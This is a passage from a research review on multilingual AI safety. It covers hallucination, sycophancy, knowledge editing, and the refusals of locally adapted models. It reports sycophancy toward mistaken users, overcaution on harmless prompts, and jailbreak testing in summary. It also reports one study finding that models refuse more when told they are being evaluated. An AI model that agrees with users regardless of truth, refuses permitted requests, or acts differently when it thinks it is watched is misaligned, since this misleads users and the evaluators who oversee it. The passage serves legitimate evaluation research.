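A hallucination is a fluent but unsupported statement. Researchers can measure hallucination separately from missing knowledge by giving the model a passage that contains the answer. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) does this with MultiWikiQHalluA, a test made up of questions about Wikipedia articles. A trained classifier then flags anything in the model's answer that the passage doesn't support. The table gives the share of answers with at least one such error.

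| Model | English (%) | German (%) | Danish (%) | Icelandic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Larger models made far fewer errors in Danish and Icelandic, but even the 70-billion-parameter model made errors in about one in five Icelandic answers. Going from 32 to 70 billion parameters brought no clear improvement.

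The classifier may account for part of the gap. Thoresen and Smart trained it on false answers written by GPT-5 mini, and they warn that it may flag too many correct answers in smaller languages. It labelled about 90% of word fragments correctly in both Danish and German, so its errors probably don't explain the difference between those two. They published no comparable check for Icelandic, where the rates are highest. The models may also have misread some Icelandic passages, in which case their errors reflect poor comprehension as much as a tendency to make things up.

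Automatic checks for hallucinations seem to be less accurate outside English. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models identify hallucinations in four languages. The models were most accurate in English and least accurate in Hindi.

Questions with a false premise test more directly whether a model will admit that it has no answer. *BHRAM-IL* includes some, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" Gujarat is an Indian state, so it has a chief minister rather than a prime minister. The models had to reply that the question was invalid. Their average score was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the four Indian languages. Their score on the Odia questions dropped from 0.37 to 0.27 when the instructions were also in Odia.

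This is some of the clearest evidence that a truthful habit weakens outside English. It isn't conclusive, because the scoring required a specific reply, so a model that objected to the question in its own words could lose the point. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate the questions, and bilingual reviewers checked only about 10% of the translations.

*Uhura* (2024) extended two English tests to the African languages Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and Zulu. One test has school science questions, and the other, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. Using both helps separate ignorance from untruthfulness, since a model that passes the science test in Zulu but repeats misconceptions probably understands Zulu. However, TruthfulQA was written for English, so it may miss false beliefs that circulate among Zulu speakers.

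### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages and six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They didn't ask the models to write anything. For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, then calculated how likely the model was to produce each:

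$$\text{score of a reply}=\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_N}{N}$$

Here N is the number of word fragments in the reply, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gives them, each based on the prompt and the fragments before it. Averaging avoids penalising a long reply for its length. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher than the other, for example −1.2 against −1.5.

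Shah and colleagues divided the languages into 19 high-resource ones, 14 low-resource ones such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the training after pretraining.

| Model | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Almost absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
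| Mistral-7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The sharp rise in these rates may come from the models failing to tell the two replies apart, rather than from a stronger tendency to agree with users. A model that couldn't tell them apart would prefer the agreeing reply about half the time, and the six rates in the last column average 48%. The rise was also about the same for harmless topics as for dangerous ones (18 and 20 points in Qwen, for example), as expected if the models couldn't follow the meaning.

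Chance doesn't explain all the results, because several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time for dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But a consistent difference in wording could also produce this preference. If the disagreeing replies contain rarer words, for example, a model that understands neither reply will tend to prefer the agreeing one.

For the same reason, the study depends heavily on its machine translations. Two volunteers per language reviewed them, and their ratings matched 90% of the time, but they could have agreed even if the translations were poor. A slightly awkward phrase that a reader would accept can also lower the probability the model assigns to a reply and change which reply ranks first.

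Gemma and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, were no more sycophantic in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one, which suggests that training in a language helps. Shah and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how finely each model splits words, and say they have causal evidence. But they measured only a correlation, and languages whose words models split finely usually also have little training data.

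### Correcting a fact inside a model

Retraining a model every time a fact changes would be expensive. Knowledge editing instead alters a few of the model's internal numbers so that it gives a new answer to a particular question and otherwise behaves as before. For example, after the UK's 2024 election, a developer could edit a model to complete "The PM of the UK is" with "Keir Starmer" instead of "Rishi Sunak". The ROME method makes the change in one layer of the model, and MEMIT spreads changes for many facts over several layers.

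*Breaking Boundaries* (Banerjee, Halder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether editing a model's answer in English also changes its answer in seven other languages. The study used Google Translate to translate about 550 edits from each of two standard sets. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer on one of them, CounterFact.

| Question language and model | Edited in that language, ROME (%) | Edited in that language, MEMIT (%) | Edited in English, ROME (%) | Edited in English, MEMIT (%) |
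|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Mistral-7B | 83 | 73 | 50 | 54 |
| French, Mistral-7B | 83 | 79 | 49 | 51 |
| Hindi, OpenHathi | 2 | 45 | 56 | 2 |
| Tamil, Tamil-Llama | 12 | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Kannada, Kan-Llama | 21 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

About half of the edits made in English carried over to German and French, but almost none carried over to Tamil or Kannada. The most convincing evidence of failed transfer is from MEMIT in Tamil, because the same method on the same model worked 48% of the time when the edit was made in Tamil. Even edits made in Kannada usually failed, so a lack of transfer is only part of the problem for that language.

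The Hindi results are hard to explain. With ROME, edits made in English worked far better in Hindi than edits made in Hindi did, while MEMIT gave the opposite result. On the second set of facts, only 3% of English edits carried over to Hindi with either method. Each Indian language had its own model, so the table can't show which language is hardest for edits to carry over to.

In every language, these edits rarely enabled models to reason correctly from the new fact. On CounterFact, the models correctly answered at most 4% of questions that required such reasoning, even when the question and the edit were in the same European language. After an edit, a model might name Starmer as prime minister and still get the prime minister's party wrong. Developers can also correct facts by further training or by letting the model search the web, but the study tested neither.

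### Why an edit stays in one language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, studied this on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Editing methods treat a layer as a lookup table. The model turns the subject of a question into a list of numbers, called a key, and the layer returns another list that helps determine the answer. An English edit changes what the layer returns for the English key. The more another language's key for the same subject overlaps with the English key, the more of that change carries over. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the share that carries over in the same way that Oppong and colleagues calculated the retained share of the English harm signal, but used keys instead of average activations and added a weighting that protects the model's other knowledge. The share peaked at about 40% for German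 but stayed below 8% in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

Even if an English edit carried over to another language in full, it might not work there, because it is the change that English needs. Verma and colleagues calculated the change each language would need and found that much of it was at right angles to the English one, so strengthening the English edit would not supply that part. When they retrained the model to bring its representations of different languages closer together, more of the English change reached the other languages, but the edits transferred only somewhat better and the model lost some of its other abilities.

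AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, succeeded for 97% of CounterFact edits in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. Chinese has far more text online than Hindi, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the low rates. The test was also easier than the one for Tamil and Kannada, because an edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. If the model never learned the old fact in Urdu, the new answer might already be more probable about half the time, so 54% may reflect almost no transfer.

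*CLM-Bench* (2026) found that Chinese and English edits also act almost independently, so a developer can combine them to correct a fact in both languages at once. Doing so for every language a model supports would require reliable translations of each correction.

Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that factual corrections and safety patches may both work as "English-only upgrades". The evidence supports this for factual edits in small models, but these experiments didn't include safety patches. Li and colleagues found that English training against toxicity carried over to many languages.

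### Is the gap shrinking?

Reasoning clearly transfers better from English to other languages in newer models. Bajpai and colleagues compared models whose knowledge ends before January 2025 with newer ones. The median transfer score from English rose from 91% to 98% on school maths problems in ten other languages, and from 73% to 88% on academic multiple-choice questions in 28 languages, including Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof.

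Progress on recalling facts is less certain. Bajpai and colleagues describe it as stalled, based on an analysis that could group some new models with the old ones. When they divided the models by date instead, the median on ECLeKTic rose from 65% to 75%. But the older group contains only open models, while the newer one includes Claude and Gemini, so some of the rise comes from comparing different kinds of model. Within Google's open Gemma family, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 63.8% and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 68.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

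The best commercial models now lose very little accuracy in some low-resource languages. In *DeepSEA* (2026), an October test of Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on maths in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages. On science, it scored 86.5 and 86.1. Open models did much worse. On a scale of translation errors where lower is better, the best commercial result for low-resource languages was 3.5, compared with 14.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Many of the safety studies tested these two small models, so their results may be a poor guide to the strongest systems.

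A model that does well in Southeast Asian languages may not do well in those of other regions. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 for the best-resourced languages and 75.4 for low-resource African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 on the low-resource group.

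Longer tasks also show differences that single questions can miss. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested models as agents, on tasks that take many steps, in English and ten other languages. With three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% in English and 73.6% in the other languages, while GPT-5.4 completed 68.4% and 58.5%. Claude's gap grew from 9.1 to 17.5 points when it had to succeed on all three attempts, so it could still do many of the tasks in other languages, but much less reliably than in English.

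None of these recent tests measures how well a leading commercial model recalls facts in a language such as Hausa or Khmer. The closest evidence comes from ECLeKTic, which covers languages with far more text. Even in those languages, Opus scored about ten points lower when the question wasn't in the language of the original article.

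## How are locally built models made, and what happens to their safety training?

Several governments now support language models for regional languages. Singapore funds SEA-LION, which covers languages including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil, and the Indian company Sarvam AI has built a model for India's major languages. Developers who build on an existing model can end up with its grammar and knowledge but not its refusals, so the new model's safety depends heavily on which model they start from and how they train it further.

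### Buying, adapting or building

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the options for governments. They draw partly on their own work on SEA-LION and the Swiss model Apertus, so they have some stake in building, but they don't recommend any single option. They expect most countries to combine several, for example by buying a commercial model for routine tasks and keeping more control over sensitive ones. The last column of the table follows from how each option works.

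| Option | What the government does | Safety training it starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per request | Sends prompts to a provider's model | The provider's |
| Run a private copy | Licenses a finished model for its own use | The provider's |
| Add local documents | Has a bought model answer from government files | The provider's, unaltered |
| Adapt a bought or open model | Trains it further on local text | The original developer's, if that version had any |
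| Build from scratch | Trains a new model on raw text | None |

Training a model from scratch gives a government the most control, including over the values the model reflects, but requires huge amounts of data, computing power and expertise. Adapting an open model costs far less. However, Lu and colleagues note that most "open-source" developers publish a model's parameters without full details of its training. A government adapting such a model may not know whether the original safety examples included any in its own language.

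### Training from scratch

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes this route in detail. Apertus is a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, made mainly by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The team started with web pages in 1,811 languages and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, which cut about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. It then used classifiers to score pages in nine languages for toxicity and discarded the worst 5% in each. Finally, it trained the models to predict 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of code, mathematics and the remaining text.

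Filtering may make a model less likely to write slurs, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse requests. The team also applied the toxicity filter only to well-resourced languages because there was so little text in smaller ones, despite the quality problems that *Lost in Translation* describes.

Refusals therefore have to come mainly from the supervised training and preference tuning that follow. For Apertus, the data for these stages cover 149 languages and include datasets made for African languages and for Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. The count includes any language with training examples, so the models may not have seen refusals in all 149. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the models may still produce toxic text, and advise against deploying them without further alignment and testing for the intended use.

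### Continued pretraining of an open model

Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, tried both routes. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs funded their group of six research institutions to make Polish models for research, business and public services. The group trained one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. It needed about 2.2 tokens per Polish word, compared with 3.1 for Mistral-7B, and its grammar was good. But it often invented facts and did worse than other models of its size. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training text, since they had under 200 billion tokens and leading models train on trillions.

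They therefore adapted open models from Meta and the French company Mistral, in five steps:

1. Choose a parent model. Developers often release both a base version, straight from pretraining, and an instruct version, which has also learned to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful ones.
2. Continue pretraining the parent on mostly Polish text.
3. For some models, finish with about 500 million tokens of higher-quality text, including questions and answers.
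4. Train the model on instructions paired with good answers. The full set has 77,574 examples, about half of which people wrote or adapted.
5. Apply preference tuning.

The published PLLuM models were all built from base versions, so they inherited no refusal behavior. In the group's own tests, Meta's instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.7%. The Polish model built on the same base had an ASR of 78.6% after instruction training and 0.8% after preference tuning. The Polish model never had Meta's safety training, and instruction training alone didn't replace it, so the 78.6% shouldn't be read as damage from the Polish text.

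Preference tuning required Polish examples, which were hard to find. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, notes a lack of public annotated datasets on language model safety in Polish. Kocoń and colleagues first machine-translated English preference data, but only about 5% of it survived human checking. They then made their own set. 33 annotators wrote most of the prompts, open models generated answers, and people ranked or rated the answers. This produced 57,374 pairs of answers, and about 10,000 examples concerned controversial or sensitive subjects.

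Training on the Polish set alone gave the best results overall. Models trained on English or mixed data were competitive on safety but wrote less natural Polish, so the Polish data seems to have helped mainly with language quality.

Rankings supplied 96% of the preference pairs. The annotators ranked answers first by correctness and helpfulness and used safety mainly to separate similar ones, so a dangerous but helpful answer could in principle have ranked above a refusal. Kocoń and colleagues think extensive adversarial training during this stage probably explains the low final attack success rate.

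### What can public-sector text contribute?

Public-sector text was attractive to the PLLuM team partly because Polish copyright law doesn't protect legislation, official documents or patent specifications. The team could use these freely in models for public release, while most other recent text needed a licence.

Official and institutional sources supplied just over 3 billion tokens, or about 2% of the 140 billion in the full Polish collection. Their share may be much higher in the models that businesses can use, whose Polish training text was limited to sources with suitable legal terms. Kocoń and colleagues give conflicting sizes of about 5, 8 and 30 billion tokens for this smaller collection. If all the official text qualified, it could make up 10% to 60% of the collection, depending on which size is correct.

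Apertus, by contrast, shows that a national model need not depend on such text. The clearest public-sector source in its training data is Europarl, the translated proceedings of the European Parliament. Europarl and another collection of translations together contain 21 billion tokens, about 0.14% of the total. The crawled web pages presumably include government sites too, but the team did not pretrain on the potential Swiss sources listed in an appendix.

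Public-sector text might also teach a model the names of local services and how they work. Kocoń and colleagues asked models 100 questions about Polish public administration and gave them official passages to consult. Meta's instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.7 out of 100, and the Polish model scored 85.8 after instruction training. However, that training included up to 5,000 similar exercises based on government web pages, which may explain more of the gain than the official text in pretraining does.

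The Polish model also scored 92.9 for "safety" on this test, although the same version had an ASR of 78.6%. Safety here meant stating when the passages contained no answer and avoiding offensive words, so a model can answer questions about official documents carefully and still help with most harmful requests.

Laws and tax guidance contain few, if any, examples of an assistant refusing to help. They describe crimes in local terms, which could help a model recognise a harmful request. But Aziz and colleagues found that models often detect harm in low-resource languages without refusing, so better recognition alone may not make a model refuse.

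Official language also differs from the way most people write. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project to add languages to existing models, provides some evidence that this matters. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, has too little text for a language model to learn it directly, so the researchers built a translator to connect users to an English-language model. The translator's main public source of training text was the record of debates in Nunavut's legislature, though they also used news articles, children's books and synthetic translations.

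When translating into English, the translator had BLEU scores of 36 to 40 on legislative debates, 28 on news and 27 on children's books. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Microsoft's existing commercial translator also did worse on news and children's books than on debates, so those texts may be harder to translate. In a system like this, the English model's safety training applies only if the translation preserves what makes a request harmful.

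After removing duplicates from the Polish collection, Kocoń and colleagues classed 83% of the text as colloquial or spoken in style and under 3% as official. Actual dialogue made up only about 8 million tokens, or less than 0.01% of the full collection. Their cleaning software also removed sentences that it did not classify as Polish, which probably discarded some code-mixed text. The finished models still showed English influence. Testers found emails in correct Polish that opened and closed with phrases translated directly from English.

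### How harmless training weakens refusals

A builder who starts from an instruct version does inherit its refusals, but further training can weaken them, even if the new text is harmless. Continued pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the full set of parameters, and p is the probability the model gives to each token xₜ given the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model predicts the text better. If the text is Polish tax guidance, the loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses to help with a burglary. Training can therefore make a change that improves the model's predictions of the tax text but weakens its refusals.

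In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make models less safe. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect in later models. They took four models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on school maths problems or medical questions. The table shows the share of the models' answers to one set of harmful requests that a guard model labelled as harmful.

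| Model | Before (%) | After medical training (%) | After maths training (%) | After maths training and repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 12.5 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 23.5 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 | 20.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Both kinds of training made every model less safe. For the repair, Djuhera and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then checked whether the changes in each layer of the maths-trained model were consistent with the original safety training. Where they weren't, the researchers blended in changes from the safer copy, leaving the other layers alone. This brought harmful answers below the original level in three of the four models, with little or no loss in maths. The researchers seem to have used the same harmful requests to decide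 how many layers to blend and to measure the results, which may make the results look better than they are, but the improvements were similar on a second set of requests.

These experiments changed only a small set of added parameters and didn't teach the models a new language. Continued pretraining usually changes more parameters over much more text, so it could do more damage to safety training. Builders have a reason to accept that risk, since Zamir and colleagues found that changing all of a model's parameters worked better than changing a small added set when teaching it Chichewa, a language of Malawi.

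### Merging an adapted model with its aligned parent

Zamir and colleagues used a simpler kind of merging to add Chichewa and Māori to Google's Gemma 3. They started with the base version and continued pretraining on equal parts of local web text, English text, and English text translated into the local language. The Chichewa mixture had only 433 million tokens. They then trained the model on instructions in both languages. Like the PLLuM models, the resulting language expert did not inherit the instruct version's safety training.

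To add some of it back, they combined the parameters of three models:

$$M = G_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(G_{\text{instruct}} - G_{\text{base}}) + \beta\,(E - G_{\text{base}})$$

The first bracket contains the changes Google made to turn the base version into the instruct version, including its safety training. The second contains the changes that produced the language expert, E. They can be added because both models started from the same base, so their parameters still correspond. A model trained from scratch has no aligned parent to merge with in this way.

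For Chichewa, the researchers used α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. These add up to 1, so the base terms cancel, leaving a weighted average:

$$M = 0.4\,G_{\text{instruct}} + 0.6\,E$$

If a parameter is 3.0 in Google's instruct version and 1.5 in the Chichewa expert, it becomes 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 1.5, or 2.1, in the merged model. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter models' results on three English tests.

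| Test | Google's instruct version | Chichewa expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, social bias (higher is better) | 59.34 | 48.66 | 54.25 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity (higher is better) | 81.49 | 42.45 | 77.55 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |

Merging closed about half of the gap between the expert and Google's model on the bias test, and 90% and 75% of it on the two toxicity tests. The merged model also kept a large gain in Chichewa, averaging 50.9 on a range of tests in the language, compared with 36.9 for Google's model. Results for Māori were similar. The 12-billion-parameter merged models matched or beat Google's on the first two tests, but their score on RealToxicityPrompts was still about four times as high (0.85 compared with 0.21).

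None of these tests measures refusals, and none is in Chichewa or Māori. Zamir and colleagues think merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. They chose the merging weights that gave the best average accuracy in Chichewa and English, without considering safety. Giving Google's model more weight might preserve more of its safety training, but the merged model would probably be worse at Chichewa.

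## Do locally built models narrow the gap or widen it?

Tests of locally built models have had mixed results. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, refuses harmful requests almost as often in five Indian languages as in English. However, some models for Thai, Indonesian and Kazakh users give more harmful answers than the models they are based on, or than standard models of the same size.

A model can also have a small gap between languages and be unsafe in all of them. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the Indonesian and regional-language prompts that Aziz and colleagues later used. Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asia, gave unsafe answers to 40.2% of the formal Indonesian prompts and 39.2% of the Javanese ones. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had a larger gap but was much safer in both languages, with rates of 7.2% and 12.0%.

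### Are adapted models less safe than their parents?

The broadest comparison of national models is *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Seoul National University. It defines a sovereign model as one that domestic institutions build, largely from local data, as a national alternative to English-centred models. The researchers tested ten models' knowledge of six countries, in each country's main language. To test safety, they combined each of ten harmful requests with each of 75 ready-made texts meant to get round a model's safeguards, for 750 prompts per model.

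Meta's Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 15.6% of these prompts. Typhoon, a Thai adaptation of it, did so for 34.0%, and an adaptation for Nordic languages by the research institute AI Sweden did so for 70.8%. Typhoon's rate was therefore 2.2 times Llama's, and the Nordic model's was 4.5 times Llama's. Chae and colleagues describe both adaptations as roughly two to three times as vulnerable as the original, which is too low for the Nordic model. When the researchers sent the ten requests without any added text, Llama answered none, Typhoon answered one and the Nordic model answered five.

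These results are about safety in general more than about language. The published requests are in English, so if the test used them unchanged, it can't show whether Typhoon is more or less safe in Thai. The test also used only one attack method, and its 750 answers are to variations on ten requests, which is much weaker evidence than answers to 750 different requests. The safety results cover nine models, all now old, and leave out GPT-4o and the Korean model HyperClovaX, both of which were in the knowledge test.

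The cause of the higher rates is also uncertain. Earlier experiments showed that further training can weaken refusals, but this can't happen to a model adapted from a base version that was never trained to refuse. Chae and colleagues note that the developers of Typhoon and the Nordic model documented no safety measures, so the higher rates may come from a lack of safety training. High rates are also not limited to adapted models. The highest, 73.6%, belonged to Ministral-8B, which Mistral built itself.

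Azmi and colleagues made a similar comparison in Indonesian. They found that SahabatAI, an Indonesian model built by further training Google's Gemma 2, gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of formal prompts and 19.8% of colloquial ones, compared with 4.4% and 4.8% for Google's own instruct version. The judge, GPT-4o, counted misinformation and cultural offence as unsafe, as well as help for criminals, but it judged both models on the same prompts.

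Another of their results could support either side, because it is unclear which version of SEA-LION, the Singaporean model, they tested. They list it as having 9 billion parameters, but the version they identify in a footnote is an 8-billion-parameter adaptation of Llama. SEA-LION gave unsafe answers to 11.0% of the formal prompts. If the footnote is right, it was considerably safer than Llama-3.1-8B, which gave unsafe answers to 19.8%. If they tested a 9-billion-parameter version built on Gemma, it was less safe than Gemma.

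In Kazakhstan, where many people speak both Kazakh and Russian, some locally built models compare better with Llama on safety than others. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 3,786 Kazakh prompts and 4,383 Russian ones. Most of the prompts were adapted from a Chinese safety test, and the rest were written about Kazakhstan or Russia. The smaller KazLLM, a Kazakh model, was much less safe in Kazakh than Llama-3.1-8B. The larger KazLLM matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Sherkala, another Kazakh model, was slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B.

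The next table combines these comparisons. Rates from different studies aren't comparable because the studies used different prompts and definitions of harm.

| Local model | Compared with | Study | Unsafe answers, local model (%) | Unsafe answers, comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon (8B) | Llama3-8B | Chae and colleagues | 34.0 | 15.6 |
| Nordic model (8B) | Llama3-8B | Chae and colleagues | 70.8 | 15.6 |
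| SahabatAI (9B) | Gemma-2-9B | Azmi and colleagues | 13.6 | 4.4 |
| KazLLM (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B | Goloburda and colleagues | 25.2 | 14.1 |
| Sherkala (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B | Goloburda and colleagues | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| KazLLM (70B) | Llama-3.1-70B | Goloburda and colleagues | 11.9 | 12.0 |

Four of the six local models were clearly less safe, and the other two were about as safe. A one-point difference in the Kazakh results means little, because GPT-4o judged those answers and its labels matched human labels only 90.4% of the time. About a third of the Kazakh prompts were harmless and only sounded dangerous, so the rates for harmful prompts alone are probably higher.

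A larger Thai test found no consistent effect of adaptation on safety. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful prompts in Thai and compared general-purpose models with their Thai and Southeast Asian adaptations. Some adaptations had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the original model, and others had a lower one. The researchers suggest that the result depends on the training data, particularly whether developers include safety examples and filter out harmful text. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones from the same family.

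This test could favour Typhoon. Several of the researchers work for the Thai business group that develops it, and 19.2% of the prompts come from data that Typhoon's developers had used for the safety training of Typhoon 2. The Typhoon 2 models may therefore have been trained on some of the test prompts. If so, the effect of adaptation on those models could be worse than the results suggest.

SeaLLMs, a model for Southeast Asian languages, is the best evidence that a regional model can be as safe as a commercial one. Its 7-billion-parameter version performed about as well as the commercial models in the Thai test. In Azmi and colleagues' test, it gave unsafe answers to 7.2% of formal Indonesian prompts, the same as Claude 3 Haiku and less than GPT-4o's 9.2%. But neither test included harmless prompts, so some of this apparent safety could be over-refusal.

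### Which models have the smallest gap between languages?

The strongest evidence for a local model comes from India. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The table shows the refusal rates when the models received no hint that they were being tested. The averages cover the five Indian languages.

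| Model | Harmful refused, English (%) | Harmful refused, Kannada (%) | Harmful refused, Indian average (%) | Harmless refused, English (%) | Harmless refused, Indian average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (24B) | 82.4 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 | 93.0 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

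Sarvam-M's refusal rate for harmful prompts varied the least across the six languages, staying between 76.9% and 82.4%, while Qwen3's fell by 17 points between English and Kannada. Sarvam-M also refused few harmless requests, so general caution doesn't explain its small gap between languages.

But Sarvam-M, the Indian model, wasn't clearly the safest in Indian languages. Gemma, a general-purpose model, refused more harmful prompts on average, and its refusal rate for them was 21 points higher in Kannada than in English. Some of that difference was overcaution, since Gemma also refused 14.5% of harmless prompts in Kannada, compared with 1.0% in English. Subtracting the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for harmful ones gives similar averages across the five Indian languages, about 76 points for Gemma and 74 for Sarvam-M.

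Sarvam AI made Sarvam-M by further training Mistral Small 3.1, a French model that Garg and colleagues didn't test. If the gap between these languages was already as small in Mistral's model, the Indian company's training didn't narrow it. The training probably did help, since Sarvam-M also did well in the earlier test of sycophancy in low-resource languages such as Hindi and Tamil.

The judge could also have hidden some differences. It counted any answer without substantive help as a refusal, which would include some deflections. A native speaker checked 320 of the Telugu labels and disagreed with 68, all of them answers that the judge had labeled as refusals and the speaker considered compliant. Most of these disagreements came from four prompts. The Telugu refusal rates are therefore probably too high. In the other Indian languages, the judge's labels matched native speakers' at least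 92.8% of the time.

Garg and colleagues tested whether models behave differently when told they are being evaluated. When a note before the prompt said that the conversation was a formal safety test, Qwen3's refusals of harmful Kannada prompts rose from 63.8% to 88.9%. Sarvam-M's rose from 77.9% to 89.4%, so its lead over Qwen3 shrank from 14 points to 0.5. Qwen3 can evidently recognise and refuse many more harmful requests in Kannada than it usually does.

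The note may work partly as an instruction, since it describes the test as a check for compliance with harmful requests. Even so, if a model recognises a safety test without being told, the test could show a smaller gap than users would experience. The note also made Sarvam-M more cautious with harmless requests, raising its refusal rate for harmless Bengali prompts from 8.5% to 15.0%.

The Indonesian results are much less favourable to local models. Azmi and colleagues tested each model only in the languages it supports, using the same 500 prompts in each. They didn't test English, so the comparison here is with formal Indonesian.

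| Model | Unsafe, formal Indonesian (%) | Unsafe, Javanese (%) | Unsafe, Sundanese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| SEA-LION | 11.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

SahabatAI and SEA-LION had higher rates of unsafe answers and larger gaps than the two commercial models. A developer can evidently teach a model to answer in Sundanese without teaching it to refuse equally well. GPT-4o may have judged its own answers too generously, but that wouldn't explain Claude's low rates.

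Sailor2's high rate of unsafe answers seems to come largely from a lack of safety training. Azmi and colleagues trained it on 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o. Unsafe answers fell from 40.2% to 7.0% in formal Indonesian and from 39.2% to 9.0% in Javanese, although the training included no Javanese. The model's scores on six tests of Indonesian knowledge and language changed by less than a point. The safety test included no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure how often the retrained model would refuse ordinary questions. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, so the improvement may be smaller in actual use.

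In the Kazakh and Russian test, local models again differed widely. The smaller KazLLM answered 94.5% of English prompts safely and 74.8% of Kazakh ones, a gap of 19.7 points. The gap was 12.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9 for Sherkala. YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, was least safe in English, with safe answers to 80.3% of prompts, compared with 90.7% in Kazakh and 93.6% in Russian. This fits the idea that a model is safest in the language its developer concentrates on, though Goloburda and colleagues didn't examine how Yandex trained its model.

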